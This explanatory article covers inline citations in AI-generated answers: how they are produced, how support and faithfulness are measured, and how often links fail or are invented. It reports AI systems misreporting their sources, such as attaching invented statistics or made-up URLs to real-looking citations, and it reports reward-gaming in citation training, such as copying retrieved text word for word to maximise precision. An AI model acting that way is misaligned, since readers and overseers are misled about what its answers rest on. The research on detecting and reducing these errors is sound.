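# Inline source citations in AI-generated text: what they let a reader check and what they cannot guarantee

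## What a citation attached to a sentence claims

An inline citation in AI-generated text is a mark attached to a sentence, such as a bracketed number or a linked website name, that points to a source for what the sentence says. Chatbots, AI search engines and research agents add these marks to the answers they write after searching the web. The convention comes from scholarship and journalism, where an author who cites a page has normally read it and is responsible if it doesn't support the sentence. Software can add the same mark even when the page hasn't been read and no one takes responsibility for the citation.

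Citations look different from product to product. In ChatGPT, a reader selects a citation to open the page behind it, or hovers over it in a desktop browser for a preview. A Sources button shows the cited pages along with other relevant links (OpenAI, *Searching the web with ChatGPT*). Google offers AI Overviews, which are summaries above its search results, and AI Mode, a conversational version. Until May 2026, the links in both tended to appear at the end of an answer or in a side panel, according to PPC Land's *Google adds 5 outbound link features to AI Mode and AI Overviews*. Google then announced that more links would appear right beside the relevant text, with the name of the site or page shown on hover (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). Deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, add further features for tracing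 sources. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a report with citations or source links, a section listing the sources used, and a history of the research.

Each citation on the screen has a small data record behind it. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, lists what the record holds: the page's address, its title, and up to 150 characters of the cited text. Developers who show the results to the public must make the citations visible and clickable. In a sample answer from Anthropic, one sentence gives the birth date and birthplace of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The Wikipedia extract in the citation record gives his dates but breaks off mid-word without mentioning his birthplace. The birthplace may well be further down the page, but a reader who stopped at the extract could not tell.

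### Why developers added them

Language models write fluent text from patterns learned in training, and they invent some of what they write. Researchers call this hallucination. An invented sentence reads like a sound one, and without a citation the reader cannot see where either came from. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, wrote that the reader must then either accept the claim blindly or verify it alone. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, surveyed 200 people and found that those who had used both kinds of tool preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions. Their reasons included the variety of sources and knowing where the information came from. They liked chatbots for convenience and for answers fitted to their own question.

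Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that citations let readers easily check a claim against its source, and that a model that follows the passages it cites should make fewer mistakes.

The second benefit depends on giving the model something to follow, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. A retriever converts the question into a list of numbers, compares it with similar lists for a store of passages, and picks the closest matches. The system then adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer. The store in 2020 was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each; chatbots with web access now send queries to search engines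 instead. The system has a record of what it fetched, so it has something to cite. But the model can still use what it learned in training. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the 2020 model still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Some of those answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, and the rest came from training. Lewis and colleagues counted this as a strength, and it does help with answering questions, but it complicates citation because the documents retrieved for an answer may not be its source.

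The first systems to cite in this way did so partly to help the people training them. For *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and collect extracts, so that human raters could judge an answer's accuracy without doing their own research. DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick and colleagues, March 2022) put a word-for-word quotation beside each claim. Bing Chat and Perplexity were already answering the public with web references when Gao and colleagues released ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically, in May 2023. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counted nine studies that had reused ALCE. OpenAI opened ChatGPT search to all logged-in users on 16 December 2024 (*Introducing ChatGPT search*, 2024). When it launched its deep research agent in February 2025, it promised clear citations that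 would make the information easy to verify.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out the standard test for whether a source supports a sentence. They called their framework "attributable to identified sources". A sentence S is attributable to the passage P that the system cites if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, S". ALCE and the work of Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin both build on this test.

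Rashkin and colleagues apply the test to a chatbot answering questions about George Harrison. Asked how old he was when his first solo album came out, the chatbot replies, "he was 25 years old." That sentence can't be tested on its own because it doesn't identify who "he" is or when he was 25. The hearer first has to use the conversation to restore the full meaning, which is that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968). It doesn't state his age, but a hearer can do the subtraction and affirm the sentence.

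So support allows for some inference, and how much is a matter of judgement. Another of their examples adds up the running times of three films to get 558 minutes for the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy. The arithmetic is easy, but the hearer also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy, and not every hearer will.

The words "according to" also mean that a sentence can pass the test without being true. A guest can agree that, according to the brochure, the hotel is by the sea, while knowing that it is two miles inland. Rashkin and colleagues intended this, and left the quality of the source and the factual accuracy of the sentence to other measures. Support is therefore a relation between two texts. In everyday terms, a source supports a sentence when a careful reader of the source would agree that everything in the sentence is there.

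### A bridge, two facts and six questions

The word "everything" is where many citations come apart. Suppose a chatbot writes: "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1934 and cost £1.2 million to build [1]." The bridge is made up. The number leads to a local history page that gives the opening year and has nothing about the cost. Anyone deciding how much weight to put on that [1] has six separate questions to ask:

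1. Does the link open?
2. Does the page support the whole sentence?
3. Did the model use the page?
4. Is the page right?
5. Does other evidence disagree?
6. Will the reader look?

The Tarrow link opens, so there is something to read. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from sources that exist but do not support the claim. It also notes that benchmarks for the second problem assume the address is real.

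**Whether the page supports the whole sentence.** The Tarrow citation fails here. A reader with the page open could affirm only "According to this page, the bridge opened in 1934." The failure is easy to miss because the page is about the right bridge and supports the first fact. Real systems also cite relevant pages that don't fully support the sentence. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and scored working links, relevance and factual support separately. For the leading models, more than 94% of the cited links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39 to 77% of cases.

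A citation at the end of a sentence does not show how much of the preceding text it covers. Onweller and colleagues counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, whereas ALCE scores one sentence at a time. In the Tarrow case, moving the [1] to just after "1934" would fix the citation without any new source. The citation would then cover only the year, which the cited page supports, and the cost would be visibly uncited. The cost might still be correct, since a missing source is not evidence that the figure is wrong.

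**Whether the model used the page.** Even if the cited page gives both the year and the cost, and so fully supports the sentence, the chatbot may have written the sentence from its training and then attached a page that looked close enough. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In the paper's example, a model can answer that Germany's capital is Berlin without using any document, then cite a page that happens to say so. It can also wrongly cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" is in it. When it picks the right page, the output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the page, so the reader cannot tell the two apart.

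Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. The causal condition distinguishes faithfulness from support. A document can also influence a statement without supporting it, for instance when a model takes a figure from a page and garbles it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish corroborative sources, which back the output, from contributive sources, which influenced it, though by "contributive" they chiefly mean training data.

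A reader who only wants to know when the bridge opened might reasonably not care what part the cited page played in the writing, as long as it confirms the year. The distinction matters more when the reader cannot confirm the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training, then attaches a document that happens to agree. The model might have written the same answer if the document had contradicted it, and a patient who could not follow the document would have seen the same reassuring citation.

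A sentence can match its cited page and still be false. Local histories get dates wrong, and a model that accurately copies a wrong date produces a false sentence that its source supports. Menick and colleagues found a clearer example with GopherCite. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the Wikipedia article on the drink, which reports the advertising slogan. Human raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported. The question came from TruthfulQA, a set designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Across that set, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Ordinary questions would not produce a gap that wide, but the explanation Menick and colleagues offer applies more broadly. Hardly anyone publishes a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a system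 that has to quote something finds nothing true to quote.

A citation shows the page the system picked, but not the other evidence it passed over, which may disagree. Suppose a sentence cites a local history page that says the Tarrow Bridge opened in 1934, while the county archive says 1935 because only the footway was in use in 1934. The local history page is not exactly wrong, but a reader who saw both would write a more careful sentence. Comparing the sentence with its cited source won't reveal the archive's date, so finding it takes another search. Nakano and colleagues warned in 2021 that their training procedure, which rewarded references that raters found convincing, gave models an incentive to cherry-pick.

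Developers know that their citations can fail, and they leave much of the checking to the user. OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect". It advises people to open the source, see whether it supports the answer, check its date, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. This is sound advice, but following it takes most of the work that the citation seemed to save. Readers may skip this work. Nelson Liu, a Stanford researcher who audited four AI search engines in 2023, says in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that he almost never checks the sources when he reads Wikipedia: "I just trust it."

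Trust of that kind is reasonable when a source has earned it, but citations in AI answers may create it too early. Nakano and colleagues noted that WebGPT's answers looked more authoritative than GPT-3's, partly because of the citations, and that people might rely on them too much as a result. A reader who never clicks the [1] after the Tarrow sentence can't tell that the source supports the year but not the cost.

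## How citations get into generated text

Depending on the system, the model may have written the [1] along with the Tarrow sentence, or separate software may have added it after the answer was finished. Some systems also quote the passage they cite. Developers can train a model to cite better, whichever method it uses.

### The model writes the mark with the sentence

In some systems, the software gives each retrieved passage an identifier and includes the labelled passages in the model's input. After writing a sentence that draws on a passage, the model adds that passage's identifier between special markers. The software then looks up each identifier's address and replaces the marked identifier with a link.

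According to OpenAI's developer guide *Citation formatting*, a developer first decides how large a piece of text the model can cite. Citing a whole document is easy but imprecise, since a link to an employee handbook doesn't show which rule the answer relies on. Citing a range of lines is more precise but harder for the model. For most systems, OpenAI recommends a size in between, such as a single paragraph of a contract. It also advises developers to have the model write the identifier and leave the exact location to software, because mixing the two too early tends to cause formatting errors. OpenAI trained its models on particular citation markers, and unfamiliar formats lead to more citation errors, especially on complex tasks or when the model has little room to reason.

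The rest depends on instructions to the model. Sample prompts in the guide tell it never to invent an identifier, to cite only retrieved sources that directly support the text, and to cite the conflicting sources when they disagree. Software can enforce the first rule by checking identifiers against the list of real ones, but it has no such list for checking whether a source supports the text. If a fact came from passage 5 and the model cites passage 3, the link still works and nothing looks wrong.

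Under one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the model should put citations at the end of the paragraph unless the paragraph is long. Under another, it should put them at the end of the sentence they support. How much text a citation covers can therefore depend on an instruction the reader doesn't see.

The data record behind the link doesn't always make clear which words came from the source. When a Gemini model searches the web, Google returns each citation with an address and two numbers marking where the cited stretch of the answer begins and ends. Google's sample code prints that stretch under the label "Cited text". In its example, this is "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", next to a link to Al Jazeera. Those words come from the model's answer and are not a quotation from Al Jazeera.

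The model may also omit all inline citations from an answer even when the feature is turned on, as xAI warns in *Citations*, its documentation for the Grok models. xAI also gives developers a list of every URL the system encountered, including pages it rated as not relevant enough. OpenAI offers a similar list, which is often longer than the set of citations. A long list of sources under an answer is therefore weak evidence that each page contributed to it.

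When a model chooses which sentences need a citation, its choices differ from people's. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared the two on 5,192 Wikipedia sentences and found that models matched people's choices a little over 60% of the time on average. Models were more likely than people to pick sentences that already carried Wikipedia's "Citation needed" tag, and less likely to pick sentences with numbers or people's names. Training the models on people's choices improved the match by 5.76% on average. A figure may therefore lack a citation because the model failed to add one, not because the figure is common knowledge.

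### A matcher adds the marks afterwards

Other systems write the whole answer before looking for sources. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service for this. A developer sends the service a finished answer and up to 200 reference passages. It identifies the sentences that need checking, compares them with the passages, and attaches a citation where its confidence reaches a threshold, 0.6 by default. A higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every answer before showing it.

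The service doesn't cite a sentence that is only partly right. In Google Cloud's example, it receives two passages about the film *Titanic* and the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet". The sentence gets no citation because Winslet was in the film but Pitt wasn't. Under the same rule, the Tarrow sentence would have appeared without its [1], and a reader would at least have known that something was missing.

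Matching can still attach a citation to the wrong passage. In another example on the same page, the answer gives 1997 as the film's release year. One passage states the release date, but the answer cites the other, which describes the ship and its sinking and never mentions 1997. The answer's overall support score is 0.99. This may be a slip in the documentation rather than real output, but a reader would not be able to tell from a high overall score that one citation was misplaced.

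The service accepts any text, including text written by a person, and receives no information about where a sentence came from. A matcher therefore always post-rationalizes, finding sources for sentences that are already written, whereas a model that cites as it writes only risks doing so. Some methods try to do better by examining signals inside the model, such as which parts of its input it weighted most while writing. *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that these methods work on models without special training but need more computation.

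In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), Saxena, Padia and colleagues compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, using the same small Llama model for all but one of the methods. Each dataset had a reference list of correct citations. They measured coverage, the share of the list that a method cited, and correctness, a score that combines precision and recall against the list. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, citing while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 75% correctness and 74% coverage. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures, with 42% correctness against 21% and 75% coverage against 37%.

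Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, but their evidence is mixed. Agreement with a reference list doesn't directly measure support, because a page outside the list may also support a sentence. The FEVER comparison was also uneven, since the matcher received a fixed claim while the other method had to write the claim itself. Human checkers assessed support directly and found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of cases for citing afterwards and 69% for citing while writing.

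Retrieval made a larger difference than when the model added citations. For a model that cited as it wrote, correctness on FEVER rose from 27% with the question alone to 77% with retrieved passages.

### Citing exact passages

Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source document. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a way to ensure that it does. The software first splits each document into sentences. The model then writes its answer and, for each claim, gives a short pointer to one or more of those sentences. The software copies the text at that location into the citation record, so the model can't introduce errors by retyping it.

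In an earlier version of the page, from 2026, Anthropic therefore promised that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents supplied. A valid pointer leads to a real passage, but that passage may not support the claim. The feature also doesn't guarantee that a citation will appear at all, and on the current page Anthropic tells developers who use it to extract data to check that each value has one. Scanned pages without machine-readable text can't be cited. When Anthropic (2025) launched the feature, it described references to the exact passages that Claude "uses to generate responses", but a valid pointer can't show that Claude used the passage.

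Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested how well models can pick out the right passage. In their framework, FullCite, the model has to follow every claim with a document's identifier and a passage copied word for word from that document. They tried three ways of getting two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to do this:

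- Prompting. The model receives instructions to quote exactly, and nothing enforces them.
- Constrained writing. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. Software tracks whether it is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation, and inside a quotation blocks any next piece that would depart from the document.
- Repair. The model writes freely. If a quotation is slightly off, software replaces it with the most similar passage in the named document, provided that enough of the words overlap.

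The models were better at choosing the right document than the right passage. With prompting alone on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Qwen scored 58.1 out of 100 for choosing documents and 6.2 for choosing passages. Repair raised the passage score to 24.2, and constrained writing raised it to 17.4. The gains were much larger on ASQA, a set of general questions answered from Wikipedia, where repair raised Qwen's passage score from 12.8 to 61.9. But repair lowered Gemma's passage score on BioASQ from 28.8 to 20.9.

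These scores measure overlap with a reference passage, and a different passage might support the claim just as well. When Yeginbergen and colleagues used a judge model to score whether the quoted passages supported the claims, the averages were high for every method. They are cautious about signs that a claim and its quotation agree closely, because the generating model writes the two together and tends to make them alike.

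The strict rules left some questions unanswered. If the model broke the required format, the system tried again up to three times. If those attempts also failed, it reported that it couldn't answer from the documents. It gave this response around 40% of the time on ASQA, perhaps because some answers had to be inferred from the documents and didn't appear in a sentence that the model could copy.

The models also cited earlier documents more often. Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two, compared with 40% if they had been spread evenly. A retriever usually puts its best matches at the top, so some preference for early documents can make sense in a working product, but it becomes a problem when a later document has better evidence.

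### What a checked quotation settles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, checked quotations at a larger scale, using 102 articles whose contents they knew well. The articles all use the term "Spanish plume", which refers to a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The researchers gave the PDFs to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents a user uploads. Each tool had to fill in a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation and its page number. A script then searched the PDFs for every quotation, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation.

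Codex gave 100 quotations, and all of them appeared word for word on the cited page. Claude gave 101, all word for word, but three had the wrong page number. NotebookLM gave 101 but changed the wording of seven without marking the changes. Of its 94 exact quotations, 52 were not on the cited page by either PDF or printed page number.

The same rows recorded whether each article discussed the Spanish plume in substance or only mentioned it. An earlier review by human experts had found 18 articles of substance and 84 passing mentions. All three tools recognised the 18, but Codex also labelled 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude 34. Codex had the best record on quotations, and a researcher who checked every one would have found no mistakes, but would still have badly overestimated how much had been written on the subject.

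The three tools then wrote syntheses of the literature. NotebookLM's contained two direct quotations, both with errors. One had the wrong page number. The other was a real sentence, but it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript, not from the article NotebookLM credited. Someone searching for the words alone would have found them without learning that they were misattributed, so a useful check has to look for the words in the named document. That was easy in the database, where each quotation had its own cell next to its article and page, but in the syntheses someone had to find and check each quotation by hand.

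Checking a quotation confirms its wording, and also its location if the check covers the document and page. It doesn't confirm that the passage means the same thing out of context. Suppose the county archive has this sentence about the Tarrow Bridge: "The footway opened in 1934, but the bridge carried no traffic until the following year." A system could accurately quote "opened in 1934" and still mislead readers into thinking the bridge opened to traffic that year.

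Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*. They took word-for-word extracts that two research systems had made from web pages and used a judge model to check whether the full page supported each extract. It judged 3.8% of one system's extracts and 6.4% of the other's to be unsupported. These rates are much lower than those for most text that the systems wrote in their own words.

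A poor choice of source is harder to catch, because an extract can be exact and fair to its own page while a better page goes unquoted. The passing mentions posed a related problem, since each quotation fairly represented its sentence, but a reader couldn't tell from one sentence how little the rest of the article had to do with the plume.

### Rewarding good citations in training

Developers can also change how a model cites by training it with rewards. The model produces several answers to the same question, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. How the model learns to cite therefore depends largely on what the rule counts as a good citation.

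In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a model reads a passage from a scientific paper with one citation to recover, searches for candidates, and picks a paper. It earns a reward only if it picks the one the human author cited. Scoring takes little compute and needs no judge model. But authors sometimes cite the wrong paper, and several papers may support the same sentence, so a good choice can go unrewarded. *ATTRICITE* itself treats matching the author's choice as a proxy for finding the right source.

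*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) rewards deep research agents for support. Its citation reward is

reward = 0.6 × content + 0.4 × format,

where the content score comes from a judge model that compares statements with extracts from the cited sources. An answer with flawless formatting and a content score of only 0.5 would earn 0.7. The judge's instructions are also looser than they look. They define "fully supported" as meaning that the extract supports *most* of the information in the statement. A long sentence with one invented detail could earn full marks, and a model trained on that score has little reason to leave the detail out.

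A model may also score well in ways its developers didn't intend. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter research agent trained with rewards for citations, format and use of search, along with scoring criteria that changed during training. The paper's example of an unintended shortcut is copying retrieved text word for word, which maximises citation precision because a copied sentence always matches its source. The changing criteria let the training penalise such shortcuts when they appear. A page of pasted extracts wouldn't serve a reader's purpose either, since it is well supported but doesn't answer the question.

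Rewards of this kind seem to work. Shao and colleagues' agent scored 72.3 on a benchmark of scientific questions after learning from another model's examples, and 88.3 after training with rewards. The benchmark measures other qualities besides citation precision and recall, and the training rewarded several things at once, so citations account for only part of the gain. *MCite-RL* (2026) better isolates the effect of a citation reward by comparing training with and without one, for models that read page images as well as text. The reward improved citations on every dataset. It usually made answers more accurate too, but sometimes didn't with the smallest model, so better citations are not a reliable sign of better answers.

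### Through a deep research agent

A deep research agent can lose a citation at many points, whereas a chatbot that answers from a handful of passages can lose one at only a single point. The agent divides its work among several components, each a language model with its own instructions, and they pass text to one another. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. They studied the three systems at the top of a leaderboard for open-source research agents in May 2026: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent, and TrajectoryKit.

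All three systems work in roughly the same way. A searcher fetches web pages and produces extracts or summaries. A researcher turns these into notes with citations. An orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, which drafts the outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter, which writes the chapters.

Hirsch and colleagues checked each component against what it had received, and not against the original web pages. A researcher that faithfully repeats a searcher's invention has therefore made no mistake of its own. They sorted the mistakes into four types:

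- Hallucination: nothing that the component received fully supports the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the component's input supports the sentence, but part of the necessary text had arrived without a citation.
- Uncited output: the component received text with a citation and wrote a sentence with none. AI-Q's orchestrator had a note about Berkshire Hathaway's plan to keep most of its major holdings, with a link to the company's 1992 shareholder letter. It paraphrased the note and dropped the link.
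- Insufficient citations: the sentence has a citation, but not all the ones it needs. One note cited a press release for PwC's $1 billion investment in AI and added that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income. The percentage came from other documents, which the note didn't cite. This is the Tarrow Bridge mistake in a real system.

A judge model sorted the sentences. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of a 50-sentence sample, so small differences between the rates below mean little.

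| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

*Share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake, by component (Hirsch and colleagues). A dash means that the system has no such component or that the study did not score it.*

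The systems made the fewest errors when they worked on a single page. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise one page at a time, while AI-Q's search summaries combine all the pages found for a query and had a far higher error rate. TrajectoryKit also runs everything on a small open model, whereas the other two give their orchestrators much stronger ones. Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model explains the type of mistake better than the model's place in the chain, but they didn't test this by swapping models.

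These rates don't show which mistakes reach the reader, since an orchestrator may never use a bad note. Hirsch and colleagues therefore took unsupported sentences from the final reports and traced each error back to where it began. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began at the orchestrator and the rest at the reporter. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the system's internal notes by number, which is no use to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, every error began at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. Typically the orchestrator attached an invented statistic to a real source.

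The tracing method probably makes orchestrators look somewhat worse than they are. It starts from the final report and stops at the first component with a mistake of its own. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, the method attributes both errors to the orchestrator.

Errors that start earlier can be the hardest to see. In one AI-Q run, a search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would share its tracking data with NASA and others through joint databases. None of the pages behind the summary contained this. The researcher repeated part of the claim in a note and attached links to two real articles. The orchestrator softened the wording a little and added a third link, so the invented plan now had three working links to articles on the right subject. In another run, a researcher invented commands for a Google cloud service. The orchestrator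 replaced them with a vaguer sentence, which was harder to recognise as wrong, and kept the link to the official manual.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two small changes to AI-Q separately. One removed the researchers' written notes from the orchestrator's input, leaving only the extracts from the pages they had cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and to 69.6% with the second. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% with the first and to 91.0% with the second. Neither change made the reports noticeably worse. The test covered 50 questions, and the recall figures have standard errors of three to four percentage points, so the true gains in recall could be much smaller or larger.

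The added instruction mostly had its intended effect, as sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Other mistakes remained, and with either change about three in ten sentences that needed a source still failed the test. The judge's standard was also lenient. As in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a sentence could pass as fully supported when the cited pages backed only most of it.

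## Whether the link leads to a real page

Some citations give an address that has never existed. A language model can write a web address the same way it writes a sentence, one likely piece at a time. Many addresses start with a site's name, followed by a section, a date and a few words from the title. A model that has learned such patterns could write a plausible address on a real council's website for a page about the Tarrow Bridge, even if the council never published one.

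A system can avoid invented addresses by having software look up each one from the passage's identifier. But in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch point out that commercial products may also write addresses from what the model learned in training. They suggest that agents running many searches may blend parts of several retrieved addresses into a new one, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the companies' systems.

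Models without web search invent far more references. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The invented references always named a real journal. They also included a link more often than the genuine ones, 18% against 5%.

A link can also fail because a real page is gone, which happens to human authors' citations too. By 2014, more than 70% of the addresses cited in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer led to the original material. A reader can't tell a stale address from an invented one by clicking on it, but a web archive may have a copy of the page if it once existed.

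### Telling invented addresses from stale ones

Rao and colleagues separate the two with a pair of checks. Software first requests the address. If the server returns an error or doesn't answer, the address counts as not opening. They make an exception for the error code 403, "forbidden", because academic publishers often send it to automated visitors while letting people in. The software then looks up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An address with an archived copy from any date is stale, and an address without one is invented. In other words:

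invented = not opening − stale

The method can misclassify real pages as invented. The archive doesn't hold the whole web, so a page that disappeared before anyone archived it looks the same as a page that never existed. Automated requests to some live pages also fail. The researchers used a full browser to revisit 65 addresses that had given connection errors and found that about half belonged to sites that were still running.

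The check can also miss invented addresses. Some servers return the success code, 200, for a missing page and show the homepage or a "not found" message. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested a random 16-character string as a page on each of 1,507 sites. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned the success code. An invented address on one of those sites would pass as a working link. If the archive has saved the substitute page, an invented address that later stops opening would count as stale rather than invented.

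Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links conservative lower bounds. That seems too confident, since gaps in the archive raise the measured rates and nobody knows the net effect of the errors.

### How many addresses fail

The main comparison uses DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with answers that other researchers had collected from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of those systems. They report 53,090 addresses in total, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes systems they left out.

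| System | Addresses | Not opening | Invented | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
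| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

*Share of addresses that failed on DRBench, from Rao and colleagues. Some figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.*

Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system, and between 5% and 18% didn't open. Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary models, so the gap reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

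Google's agent also gave the most addresses, about 113 per question. At the rate it invented them, a typical report would contain around 15 that probably never existed. A reader could easily take the long list as a sign of thorough work.

None of the four GPT models' failed addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may not have taken their addresses from search results. They interpret a large share of stale addresses as a sign that a model did search, but in an out-of-date index. The second inference is weaker, because a model can also reproduce an address from its training data that has since stopped working. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models with search, describes a model that wrote the address of an official government source from its training data. The source would have been ideal for the scientific question, but the government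 had shut the site down.

Rao and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. They collected 168,021 addresses from the search records that came with each answer, and 8.2% didn't open. These records can include pages that the answer never cites, so the results partly measure the search tools. The results also don't separate invented addresses from ones that used to work.

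Here too, having more addresses didn't mean that a larger share of them worked. GPT-5.1 had 46 per question, of which 8.5% failed, while Gemini had 11, of which 4.2% failed. But the failure rate didn't rise steadily with the number of addresses. Claude had 28 per question, fewer than GPT-5.1, and a slightly higher share of them failed, at 9.4%.

Failure rates ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Healthcare and medicine had the third-highest rate, 10.8%, mostly because of Claude, whose links failed 17.4% of the time in that field and 4.0% in mathematics. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear more often as guidelines change and health organisations rebuild their websites. If so, many of the failed links point to pages that once existed, but a patient checking an answer about a drug would still be unable to open the cited page.

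All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones do much better. When Onweller and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in a research agent, one of its 2,159 links failed, even though they counted blocked pages as failures. But in the same test, almost 6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's links failed, as did 19% of those from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model.

Invented links also appear to be rarer in everyday use than in DRBench. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by users of four chatbots. They classed 1 to 2% of cited addresses as invented, and even fewer for Grok. Some of these pages may have existed. For ChatGPT, 2% of the cited addresses that matched a search result were also classed as invented. A search engine should rarely return a page that never existed, so the archive had probably missed some real pages.

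### Checking links before the reader sees them

Software can test a link in seconds, so a system could check its links before showing an answer. Rao and colleagues released an 83-line program for this, called urlhealth. It is more cautious than their main method because it consults the archive only when a server returns a 404 ("not found") error and marks other errors as unknown.

The same three models were given the tool for 435 of the ExpertQA questions, so they could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

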